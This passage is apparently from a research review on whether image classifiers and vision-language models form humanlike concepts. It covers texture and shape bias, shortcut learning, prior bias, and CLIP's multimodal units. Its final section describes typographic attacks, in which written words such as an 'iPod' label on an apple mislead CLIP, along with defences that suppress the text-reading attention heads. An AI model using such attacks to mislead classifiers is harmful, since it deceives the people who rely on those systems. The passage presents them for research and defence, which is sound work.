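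Still, the results make it hard to argue that convolutional networks rely only on texture. A large difference also remains between the basic ResNet-50 and people, and it is one that texture bias would not lead us to expect. People kept three quarters of their accuracy when the object's outline was cut into 36 squares, presumably because they could recognise an eye or a wheel in one of them. So people depend on the overall outline less than a score of 96% might suggest. CLIP matched people almost exactly, and modern training more than doubled the basic ResNet-50's result.

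The features a network relies on also depend on what it has to classify. Burgert and colleagues trained networks of the same design on different kinds of images. They found that shape mattered most for everyday objects, while networks trained on medical images relied more on colour and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. A field of crops has no typical outline, so it would be sensible for a network to identify it by texture.

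Kim and colleagues instead built a set of 6,000 images that present each cue in as pure a form as possible. Ten of their categories have a distinctive shape, such as an hourglass, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as a strawberry. They let the network choose among all its labels and recorded the rank r it gave the correct one. A network's sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/r, so a correct first guess counts as 1 and a correct second guess as 1/2. They report the two sensitivities separately before calculating any ratio, which prevents a network that recognises neither cue from being mistaken for one that uses shape.

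On these images, ResNet-50 showed almost no preference, with a texture share of 0.49 compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Versions of CLIP and of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, preferred shape. But a test with pure cues measures how well a network can use each cue when it has only that one. A network could recognise hourglasses from their outline and still go by texture whenever shape and texture disagreed, so the figure of 0.49 doesn't refute the earlier result.

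Kim and colleagues also validate their test partly by showing that it gives the results they expected. For example, they expected adversarial training not to affect the preference for shape. It had no significant effect on their images, but it raised the cue-conflict score more than methods designed to teach shape did. This argument would be weak alone, since the expectation could be wrong, but the visual anagrams independently support it.

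### The same pieces in two arrangements

A visual anagram is a pair of pictures made of identical pieces. Doshi and colleagues used 16 square tiles that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. They made each pair with an image generator that turns noise into a picture in small steps. At each step, the generator estimated how to make the current image more like a wolf and how to make the rearranged image more like an elephant. The two estimates were then combined so that the same tiles would form both animals.

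Both pictures contain exactly the same colours and textures, so a network that ignores the arrangement of the tiles cannot tell them apart. The researchers made 72 pairs from nine kinds of animal. Their Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which a network names *both* animals correctly. Random guessing would succeed on 1/9 × 1/9 of the pairs, or about 1.2%.

They tested 86 networks, and the differences were very large:

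| Network | Training | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | Labelled photographs, sees only small patches | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled photographs | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled photographs | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images with captions | 77.8% |

The best networks came close to the human score. ViT-B/16 and the SigLIP network have the same basic design and nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, about 76% and 75%, so neither design nor general accuracy explains the gap between them. A network might score well using only the joins between tiles. BagNet-33 tests this possibility because it can detect the joins but not the whole image, and it did little better than guessing.

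The score is strict because a network must recognise both pictures in a pair. If its two answers were independent, a score of 16.7% would mean that it recognised about 41% of single pictures, well above the 11% expected from guessing. ResNet-50 may therefore be somewhat sensitive to arrangement. Some of the gap between it and the models trained on captioned images could also come from its unfamiliarity with paintings, which the pictures resemble. ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet photographs, while the other models' training data probably included many paintings.

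Doshi and colleagues have better evidence from inside the networks. They compared how similarly a network represented pairs of pictures with the same tiles but different animals, and pairs with the same animal but different tiles. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, sharing tiles made the representations more similar, but by the last layers only sharing an animal did. In ResNet-50, the pairs with the same tiles had more similar representations throughout the network.

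They also altered DINOv2, which divides a picture into small patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. The score dropped sharply when they restricted each patch in the middle layers to its close neighbours, but barely changed when they cut off the close neighbours and left the distant patches. The network's success therefore depended on combining information from distant parts of the picture, as one would expect if it was recognising how the parts were arranged.

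These results show that recognising an arrangement is different from having a high shape bias. Training on stylised pictures greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Stronger adversarial training had the same effect, which supports Kim and colleagues' expectation. Across all 86 networks, the correlation between the two scores was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. The anagram score also predicted other abilities better than shape bias did, including recognising objects in noise (a correlation of 0.81, against 0.62 for shape bias).

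### Shapes hidden in scenes

IllusionBench contains 6,874 images of ordinary scenes whose parts are arranged to form a larger shape. A person can usually see the shape by looking at the picture as a whole. The dataset hides 16 shapes in 11 kinds of scene. Shape recall measures how often a model reports the hidden shape, and scene recall measures how often it reports the scene.

Lu and colleagues ran the benchmark on a wide range of models:

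| Model | Shape recall |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.71% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.47% |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures | 14.32% |
| GPT-4o | 15.17% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 15.45% |
| ViT-L | 17.13% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.24% |

Scene recall was around 60% for most models. The vision-language models did poorly even though their prompts told them to look for a shape in the background, which makes the result harder to explain as a mere preference for reporting the scene. A network that Lu and colleagues trained on pictures adjusted to resemble what children see as their vision develops did better than all of these models.

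Size helps little on this benchmark. GPT-4o is far larger than CLIP ViT-B/32, but their scores are almost the same. However, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout all date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and newer models may do much better. The benchmark's pictures are also unusual because the scene is actually in them, so a model that reports it has not misclassified anything the way a network does when it calls a panda a gibbon.

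### Whether a humanlike score means humanlike shape

A humanlike shape bias does not show that a model represents shape as people do. The clearest counterexample is the ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures, whose shape bias of 81% is much closer to people's than to an ordinary ResNet-50's. Such training hardly improved networks' ability to recognise an arrangement of parts, and the stylised network in Lu and colleagues' comparison missed most of the hidden shapes. Doshi and colleagues examined which parts of a picture influenced a stylised ResNet-50 and found that it still relied on small patches rich in texture. It had apparently learned to rely less on some textures without learning to recognise objects as wholes.

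A low score is not good evidence of an alien concept either, because background texture can lower it and a different prompt can raise it. For vision-language models, the effect of prompts suggests that shape and texture are both available and that the model weights them differently from people. The anagrams suggest a more serious problem in an ordinary ResNet-50, which seems to represent the arrangement of parts poorly even when there is no conflicting texture. The SigLIP and DINOv2 results suggest that more varied training data or a different objective may be enough to correct this.

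A better test of a concept is how much an object can change before someone stops applying the concept to it. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) gave invented names to 90 objects, some familiar and some new, and then altered each object in up to 20 steps. Thirty people and five vision-language models, including GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated pairs of pictures from 1 to 7 on whether the altered object could share the original's name.

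Human and model ratings agreed closely on which changes mattered. Adding parts, removing parts and deforming the shape lowered the ratings most, and changes of colour or surface had much less effect. But the models kept applying the name long after people had stopped. By the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the shape, the average human rating was below 3, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6.

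Some of this may come from a tendency to agree. One of the models, Qwen2-VL, still gave a rating of 6 in 30% of cases when the researchers showed it two completely different objects. Such a tendency would be a fault in how the model answers, not in its concept, and Firestone warned against confusing these two kinds of fault.

Another difference is harder to explain by a habit of agreeing. By the last step, people rated altered versions of new objects about two points lower than altered versions of familiar ones, while the models treated the two kinds nearly alike. Tür and colleagues connect this to a psychological theory that people believe familiar categories have a hidden nature that survives changes in appearance. Most people still consider a turtle that has lost its shell a turtle, because they know what happened to it. If the theory is right, people's use of shape depends on what they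 believe about the kind of object they see, and a model could match their preference for shape exactly without sharing those beliefs.

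## Spurious cues in ordinary photographs

A network can rely not only on an object's texture, which belongs to the object, but also on things that merely tend to appear beside it. For example, cows in photographs usually stand on grass, and classifiers that recognise cows there have failed to recognise one on a beach. A network may also detect a herd of grazing sheep in a photograph of a green hillside with no animals on it.

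The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation because it holds in the data but is not part of what the label means. A rule that relies on such a link is a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. Standard tests rarely expose shortcuts because researchers usually test on a random part of the same collection, set aside beforehand, so the cows in the test stand on grass too.

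### Why networks learn the easier cue

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in one of the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance when position no longer went with shape. At least three rules fitted the training pictures, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network had no way to learn from those pictures which rule people intended.

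When several cues predict the label, it is fairly predictable which one a network will rely on. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) drew objects with ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and made two of these properties match perfectly, so that, for example, every triangle was red. They trained a network on the pictures, froze it, and fitted a simple classifier to its internal activity to measure how easily each property could be decoded. Colour was easier to decode than shape when those two matched, and shape was easier than texture. Untrained networks showed the same order, so training seems to favour whatever is already easiest to decode. Sometimes the less decodable cue even became harder to decode than it had been before training, although it predicted the label perfectly. The cue-conflict images suggested the opposite preference in ImageNet networks,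 for texture over shape.

Networks can also rely on a cue because it is easy to detect, even when another cue predicts the label better. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen gave a network strings of 32 binary digits. The first half of each string carried an easy cue, which a single weighted sum could detect, and the second half carried a hard cue, which required combining several values. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied mostly on the easy cue even when that cue matched only 80% of the time.

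Part of the reason is probably that learning an easy cue leaves little error from which to learn a second one. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the right label. The loss falls at a rate of 1 − p as the score for that label rises. With two labels, p starts at about 0.5, so the rate is also about 0.5. Once the easy cue has raised p to 0.99, the rate is only 0.01.

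Animals take shortcuts too. Rats once seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart colours they can barely see, but they were actually smelling the paint. Geirhos and colleagues heard this story by word of mouth, so it is only an illustration. Because the experiment failed to test the rats' colour vision, it gave no reason to think that they have a strange concept of colour.

### Tags, hospital markers and backgrounds

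In a well-known 2019 study, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a classifier that recognised horses well in a standard collection of photographs often relied on a photographer's tag printed on the pictures. The classifier was an older type of model than a neural network, so the study shows that a photograph collection can contain a shortcut, but it is weaker evidence of how neural networks use shortcuts.

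Neural networks have made similar mistakes in medicine. One learned to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. It could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from a metal token visible in the image, and some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset in 2019 to study such failures under controlled conditions. They cut birds out of one set of photographs and pasted them onto landscapes from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training pictures, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, the smallest of which has only 56 of the roughly 4,800 training pictures.

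In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on these pictures. Its average accuracy was 98.1%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 74.9%. The average is high because it weights each group by its share of the training pictures, and the two rare groups make up only about 5% of them. The gap was wider for hair colour in portraits of celebrities, where just 1% of the training pictures showed blond men. Average accuracy on that task was 95.3%, and accuracy on the worst group was 46.9%.

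### Separating the bird from the background

A network that gives the wrong answer for a duck on a lawn might have learned nothing about ducks. To check, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the landscapes with plain grey at test time. They compared networks whose training pictures differed in how often bird and background matched:

| Training pictures | Worst group, landscape background | Worst group, grey background |
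|---|---|---|
| Match in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Match in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Match in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network's training images included no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, and it scored below chance on its worst group. But when the background was removed, it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained on birds alone. The results followed the same pattern when the task was reversed, so that networks had to name the background and the bird was the misleading cue. This suggests that networks don't favour backgrounds in particular.

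The network's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. In a two-label task, such scores work like log odds, which helps explain the network's errors.

Suppose that the two kinds of bird are equally common and that 95% of each appear on the matching background. A water background then favours "waterbird" by 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. If the visible bird favours "landbird" by 10 to 1, the combined odds are 19/10, or 1.9 to 1, in favour of "waterbird", so that is the answer. It would be the right bet for someone who had seen only the training set. The mistake comes partly from the statistics of the pictures and partly from giving the bird too little weight, since a person who sees the bird clearly would put the odds far above 10 to 1.

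### Refitting only the last layer

If the network recognises the bird but gives the background too much weight, changing the weights should be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. They trained the network in the ordinary way on the unbalanced pictures.
2. They threw away its final layer and froze the rest, which turns each picture into a list z of 2,048 numbers.
3. They took a small set of held-out pictures, about 500, with equal numbers from all four groups.
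4. They fitted a new final layer to this set, so that the probability of "waterbird" is 1/(1 + e^−(w·z + b)).

The weights w and the constant b are the only things that change. The fitting minimises

average of −log p(correct label) + λ Σ|wᵢ|

where the second term penalises large weights and pushes those of unhelpful features to exactly zero. They repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the results.

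Accuracy for the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.9% of the network trained on balanced pictures from the start. The average fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because that average rewards using the background. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the experiment with test pictures in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on land and water, and there the average rose:

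| Test pictures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Landbird on water | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 72.9% | 92.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 96.5% | 95.1% |
| Average | 91.2% | 93.5% |

These results favour the third reading of the panda's mistake, that the network has a humanlike way of sorting but gives other cues more weight. Poor input can't be the explanation, since the bird is equally visible in every group. The network is also unlikely to have a wholly different concept, because changing one layer would not then have been enough.

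The headline result mostly shows that training on misleading pictures did not erase what the network had already learned about birds, much of it from ImageNet. When Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a final layer to an ImageNet network that had never been trained on Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group was already 88.7%. When they trained a network on Waterbirds from random weights, worst-group accuracy was only 6.9% before refitting the final layer and 53.9% after. The portraits are better evidence that a network can learn the right cue alongside the wrong one, since refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0% in a network that started from random weights.

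A successful refit also doesn't prove that the network had been using the information the refit finds. Kirichenko and colleagues joined pictures of handwritten digits to pictures of coats or dresses. After a refit, a network trained only on the digits could tell coats from dresses with 92.1% accuracy. The grey-background test avoids this problem because it uses the network's original final layer.

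Texture was harder to reweight than backgrounds. Refitting the last layer of an ImageNet network on repainted pictures raised its shape bias from 21% to 34%, while training the whole network on such pictures gave 81%. This agrees with the results from visual anagrams, which suggested that an ordinary ResNet-50 represents the arrangement of parts poorly.

Finally, a network that succeeds on Waterbirds can classify birds correctly whatever the background. It could be using the shape of the bill, the texture of the feathers or a pattern that no person can see. The researchers varied only the background, so the bird features that the network uses might still be nonhuman.

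### Units that respond to both cues

Reweighting works best if each unit in the last hidden layer responds to only one cue. Le and colleagues examined individual units in networks that classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Nearly half of the benign photographs showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. Some units responded to the lesion and others to the patch, and refitting turned off the patch units. But refitting also kept some units that responded to the lesion when no patch was present and to the patch when there was one. Changing the weight on such a unit can't remove its response to the patch while keeping its response to the lesion.

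Le and colleagues identified these units from maps of activity over the picture, which they acknowledge may be inaccurate. Their accuracy figures raise a further doubt. No malignant photographs had patches, so they pasted some in. If the original network had learned that a patch means "benign", pasting one onto a malignant lesion should have caused many errors, but its accuracy was 65.0% with a pasted patch and 64.4% without. After refitting, which was meant to remove the shortcut, the figures were 98.6% and 85.8%. A network that ignored patches would have no reason to do better with them, so the new layer may have learned a new shortcut by telling pasted patches from real ones.

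The method also requires people to know the misleading cue in advance and collect examples balanced for it. Nobody would have thought to balance a collection for photographers' tags, for example, before discovering that a classifier used them.

### Whether larger models avoid spurious cues

CLIP models are clearly less accurate at recognising animals against unusual backgrounds, even though they learned from far more varied pictures than ImageNet contains. Wang and colleagues showed this in 2024 with CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs sorted by whether the background is usual for the species. ImageNet classifiers lost less accuracy, but the comparison favours them because the researchers chose backgrounds on which CLIP did badly. SpuriVerse (2025) collected questions about photographs in which a spurious cue had misled GPT-4o, and other vision-language models also got most of them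 wrong. Because these questions were also selected for failure, the results show that such failures exist and that models share them, but give little indication of how common they are.

A better design balances the misleading cue so that it is right exactly half the time. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) does this with computer-drawn scenes of blocks, balls, cylinders and cones on a flat floor. In one scene, the question is whether a cube would fit between two other objects. The cube is near the camera and spans 132 pixels in the image, while the gap is further away and spans 60. On the floor, the gap is 1.85 units wide and the cube is 1.12, so the cube would fit. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that it would not.

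Dan compared each model's accuracy when the flat cue was right with its accuracy when the cue was wrong. At low reasoning effort, the models were 18 to 37 percentage points more accurate when the cue was right. On scenes of medium difficulty, GPT-5.5 was right 96% of the time when the cue helped and 61% when it misled. For two of the five relations, the misleading scenes were also harder in other ways, and without those two the gaps were 7 to 29 points. The models also lost 10 to 22 points on real photographs in which the object lower in the frame was farther away. More reasoning narrowed the gap for two of the models on questions about fitting, but did not close it.

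The flat cue is a typical shortcut. For four of the five relations, it gave the right answer for 82% to 99% of statements about randomly arranged scenes. When Dan gave the models the objects' coordinates on the floor and a definition of each relation, they were right 99% to 100% of the time. So their errors came from working out the layout from the picture, not from a strange concept of fitting. This is closer to the interpretation that such failures come from how models process input.

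People make part of this error too. Dan had the models draw each scene from above and scored the drawings on a scale from 0 (a copy of the flat picture) to 1 (the true layout). GPT-5.5 scored about 0 and 0.1 on two sets of scenes. Opus 5.5 scored about 0.6 on both, close to what earlier experiments found for people judging depth in real scenes. No people judged these pictures, so the comparison is only approximate.

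### When a picture contradicts what is usual

Vision-language models also apply expectations learned from text to pictures. Vo and colleagues found in 2025 that these models often described familiar objects as they usually are, even when the picture had been altered to show them differently. For example, a model might count four legs on a dog pictured with five.

Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo (2026), in *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation*, tested the same conflict with software diagrams, where boxes name kinds of things and arrows show how they are related. An arrow from "Elephant" to "Mammal" means that an elephant is a kind of mammal. They reversed the arrow, changed nothing else, and instructed the models to use only what the diagram showed. Accuracy fell by an average of 33 points for eight open models. GPT-5.4 Mini lost 10 points, while GPT-5.4 scored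 about 91% either way.

Some of the open models could hardly read arrows, even when letters replaced the names and gave no clue to the arrows' direction. But accuracy still fell by 33 points for the four that passed this check, so difficulty reading arrows does not explain the result. In one family of open models, accuracy on reversed arrows rose with model size, from 22% for the smallest to 80% for the largest.

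Adding a third box brought much of the problem back. When both arrows ran against expectation, the largest model in that family fell to 32%, GPT-5.4 Mini to 65% and GPT-5.4 to 86%. Cheng and colleagues compared these scores with those on simpler diagrams that matched expectation, so the extra box, rather than the conflict with expectation, may explain some of the loss.

Models also fail in the opposite way. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed five open models pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. The models did well at naming the colour in the picture, but when asked what colour a strawberry usually is, they often answered "blue". They were right on questions of this second kind only 18% to 56% of the time, compared with over 90% when the picture showed the object in its normal colour.

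So these models have trouble separating what a picture shows from what is usual, and they can err in either direction. Lietzow and colleagues traced part of this to a small number of attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the input. In cases where a model had answered both questions correctly, they switched off between 2.5% and 4.8% of its heads. Depending on the model, 68% to 96% of answers about the usual colour then changed to the colour in the picture, while at most 7.5% of answers about the picture changed. Both facts about the strawberry were available to the model, and a few components determined which one it reported. This resembles the case of the bird and its background, except that neither cue is spurious here and which one is relevant depends on the question.

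Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* that small open models often detect the right evidence but don't use it. In their main example, women on a beach are playing soccer while men play volleyball, and the model has to complete a sentence about what the women are playing. When the Gemma 3 4B model had followed the wording and ignored the picture, it still confirmed that the right activity was present 93% of the time, but it correctly rejected the wrong pairing only 16% of the time. However, the right answer was always "yes" to the first kind of question and "no" to the second, so a tendency to answer "yes" would produce similar scores. That tendency can't fully explain the results, because the model rejected the wrong pairing 60% of the time when it had used the picture to correct itself.

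### Natural adversarial examples and human errors

Networks misclassify some unaltered photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues collected thousands of these natural adversarial examples by keeping the pictures that a standard ImageNet classifier got wrong. Some critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis see them as evidence against it. They argue that if networks and people had converged on the same concepts, the same pictures should be difficult for both. A network about as accurate as people on ImageNet should then make humanlike mistakes, but many of its mistakes look strange.

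The collection can't settle whether networks have humanlike concepts, because it includes only photographs that people could label. This excludes pictures that confuse both people and networks, which would count in favor. Some of the remaining errors are also easy to understand, since a person glancing at a dark, shiny stone could take it for a sea lion. These errors are less foreign than those caused by imperceptible noise.

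Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that networks have humanlike concepts, but poor ones. ImageNet is a narrow test, and a network can do well on it with crude categories that would fail elsewhere. One response is that small children also have crude concepts, so if networks' concepts differed from ours only in quality, networks should make childlike mistakes. The results on shape suggest that they don't, since young children already rely on shape far more than an ordinary ResNet-50 does, but this difference might come from children's richer experience.

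People also rely on context. Geirhos and colleagues note that people respond faster to objects in their usual surroundings, though removing the surroundings affects people's answers much less than a network's. Using the background is sensible when the object is small, blurred or half hidden, and a network that never did so would be less like us. The networks trained on Waterbirds differ from people in relying more on a pond than on the bird, even when the bird is in plain view. Their training pictures gave them some reason to do this, because the background matched the type of bird in 95% of them, whereas most people have seen plenty of ducks on grass.

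## What CLIP's internal units show about written words

The writing on an object usually matches the object. If someone tapes a note reading "iPod" to an apple, a person reads the word and still sees an apple, but CLIP often reports an iPod. A typographic attack is the placing of a word in a scene to cause this error. Researchers have traced the error to particular parts of the network, which makes it a good case for asking whether a wrong answer comes from a wrong concept.

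### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and the two lists have the same length. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, write the similarity of an image I and a text t as the cosine of the angle between their lists, u and v:

sim(I, t) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

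The similarity is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Training uses images from the internet with their captions, many pairs at a time. It raises the similarity between each image and its own caption and lowers the similarity between that image and everyone else's captions. For image i, the loss is

−log( exp(s · sim(Iᵢ, tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s · sim(Iᵢ, tⱼ)) )

where the sum covers all the captions in the batch and s is a multiplier. A second loss does the same for each caption against all the images.

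CLIP can then sort pictures into categories without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification. They put each category's name into a template to make a phrase, such as "A photo of a tabby cat", and run each phrase through the text encoder. CLIP picks the category whose phrase is most similar to the image.

CLIP uses the same multiplier, s, to turn similarities into probabilities, and this exaggerates small differences. If s is 100 and an image has a similarity of 0.30 to "A photo of an iPod" and 0.25 to "A photo of an apple", the odds are e⁵ to 1, or about 148 to 1, in favour of the iPod. CLIP can therefore give "iPod" nearly all the probability even when the sentence about the apple fits almost as well.

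### Units that respond to a thing and its name

In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues recorded single neurons in the human brain that responded to particular people. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* notes that one responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name, but not to other names. Quiroga later called such neurons concept cells because they seem to respond to who the person is, whatever form the information takes.

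*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports similar units in CLIP's image encoder. One unit responds to photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him and a picture of the word "spider". A face-detecting unit in an older image classifier responded to photographs of faces, but hardly at all to drawings or text. CLIP also has units for emotions, seasons and regions of the world. A "yellow" unit responds to the colour and to the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

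To interpret a unit, the researchers looked at the pictures and written words that activated it most, and generated new images that activated it strongly. They judged 76% of a sample of 50 units interpretable. They also labelled about 650 pictures that activated a Donald Trump unit to different degrees. Of the pictures that activated it most strongly, more than 90% were related to Trump. But the unit also responded weakly to Mike Pence, his vice-president. Other units responded to related things too. A unit for Barack Obama responded to Michelle Obama, and one for "morning" responded to pictures of breakfast.

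For this reason, Goh and colleagues were wary of calling these units "concept neurons". They compared them to topics, which group things that people tend to mention together. CLIP represents most of the people it can recognise with a combination of units rather than a separate unit for each person.

These units are some of the best evidence that a network can form humanlike abstractions. A category that includes a photograph, a drawing and a name can't depend on one texture or outline. However, the units are weaker evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because CLIP learned from captions that people wrote and so did not form concepts such as Spider-Man independently of us. Goh and colleagues see the abstract units as a natural result of matching pictures with language.

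The same units are also evidence of a difference from people. If a unit responds equally to a spider and to the word "spider", its response doesn't show which of the two is in the picture. This need not be a fault, since the Halle Berry neuron doesn't distinguish the actress from her name either. People can tell them apart because other parts of the brain represent the difference. The important question about CLIP's concepts is therefore whether the rest of the network also represents this difference and uses it to classify images.

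### How often the word wins

In the best-known demonstration, Goh and colleagues taped a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it to a Granny Smith apple. CLIP classified the apple correctly without the label, but with the label it classified the apple as an iPod with near certainty. According to Gizmodo, it gave "iPod" a higher probability than it had given the correct answer. When the researchers wrote "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

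Symbols can have the same effect as words. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes how adding dollar signs to a picture of a poodle activated a unit for finance and led CLIP to classify the dog as a piggy bank.

The researchers chose these examples because they worked. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of how often such attacks succeed. The team took photographs from 100 ImageNet categories and wrote the name of a wrong category at a random place on each. Accuracy fell by 23 to 37 percentage points in five CLIP models of different sizes, and the larger models were not consistently more resistant. The added word often misled the models, but they still classified about half or more of the altered photographs correctly.

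Reading can also help CLIP classify images. In *Pixels still beat text*, which the Alignment Newsletter summarises, Stanislav Fort added a handwritten label with the *correct* name to every CIFAR-10 test picture, and CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. People would probably use the labels on such tiny photographs too, but they could easily recognise the apple without one.

### The heads that carry text

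Hufe and colleagues studied versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and keeps one extra list of numbers, which summarizes the image and becomes the encoder's output. Attention heads copy information from the patches into this list.

To find out which layers add the written word to the summary, they fitted simple classifiers to it at every layer, one to identify the object and another to identify the word. Information about the object built up gradually. Information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the word classifier was over 99% accurate in every model.

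They then looked for the heads responsible:

1. They added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to the picture went to the text.
2. They ranked the heads by this share and went down the list, switching off each head's contribution to the summary.
3. They kept a head switched off only if doing so improved accuracy on attacked pictures.
4. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by a full percentage point, or when ten heads in a row had failed to help.

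This switched off 8 of the 144 heads in the smallest model and at most about 10% in any model. The table gives accuracy on the 100 ImageNet categories. For the last column, the researchers left CLIP alone and used a separate program to find the text and blur it:

| Model | No added word | Wrong word added | Wrong word, heads off | Wrong word, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.4% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
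| ViT-L | 79.8% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 83.7% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 83.2% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

Switching off the heads raised accuracy by up to 22.06 points, recovering between 60% and 73% of the lost accuracy. It lowered accuracy by less than one point on images of the same categories without added words. It also improved accuracy on photographs of real objects with handwritten notes. In a version of CLIP adapted to diagnose skin lesions, misleading text lowered accuracy on one set of pictures from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the heads raised it to 81.4%.

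As Hufe and colleagues gradually moved the heads' attention away from the picture, the written word gradually lost influence and the object gained it. This makes it likely that the heads carry the word to the summary, because heads that were merely active when text was present would not have this effect.

Switching off the heads also lowered the models' accuracy at recognising words in pictures by 8 to 30 points, but not to zero, so other parts of the models still carry some information about the text. That may be why, in all five models, blurring the text worked better than switching off the heads.

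### Other ways of separating words from objects

*Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) had already shown that CLIP's visual and written content could be separated. Their method learned a transformation of CLIP's final output without changing the network. It did not identify which parts of the network process written words.

Joseph and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of a small CLIP model and looked for features that were more active when a picture contained added text. Switching off 495 of the 49,152 features raised accuracy on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs from 54% to 79%. The gains on two other datasets were smaller, from 66% to 72% and from 63% to 67%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 percentage points.

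The same technique helped much less with the misleading landscapes in Waterbirds. CLIP's accuracy on the worst group rose only from 22.4% to 24.6%, or to 36.6% when the researchers accepted lower accuracy on the other groups. Written words therefore seem unusually easy to separate from the rest of a picture, so success with them doesn't mean the technique can remove every misleading cue.

The methods of Hufe and Joseph both needed pictures with added text to find what to switch off, and Hufe and colleagues also needed the correct labels. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found the reading heads without either. They broke each head's activity into features and collected the pictures that activated each feature most. A feature for Siamese cats picks out pictures that CLIP represents similarly, while a feature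 for writing picks out pictures with little in common except their lettering, such as unrelated scenes containing the words "Tamron" and "Tabor". Heads whose features mostly pick out dissimilar pictures are therefore likely to be reading heads.

When Liu and colleagues suppressed these heads, average accuracy across five models rose from 57.7% to 75.3% on photographs to which an image editor had added text, for example as neon signs and billboards. The largest gain on any test was 46.9 points, on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs. The paper's summary reports a loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures of up to 1%, which is true of the average, but the largest model lost 3.3 points. Suppressing a head only when it was unusually active reduced that loss to 0.4 points.

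As a check, they suppressed the same number of randomly chosen heads, twenty times for each model. The average effect on attacked pictures ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, so the benefit depends on which heads they suppress.

They also found that the reading heads respond mainly to the look of writing. A related score measures how strongly text activates each head's features. It ranked the heads almost identically when scrambled letter shapes replaced real words in a small model (a correlation of 0.98), and similarly in a larger one (0.79). So these heads probably don't contain the concept of an iPod or of anything else a word might name. They seem to pass on written shapes, which CLIP links to meanings elsewhere. The units that Goh and colleagues found respond to meanings, but they came from a version of CLIP with a different design, so the two findings may not describe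 stages of one process.

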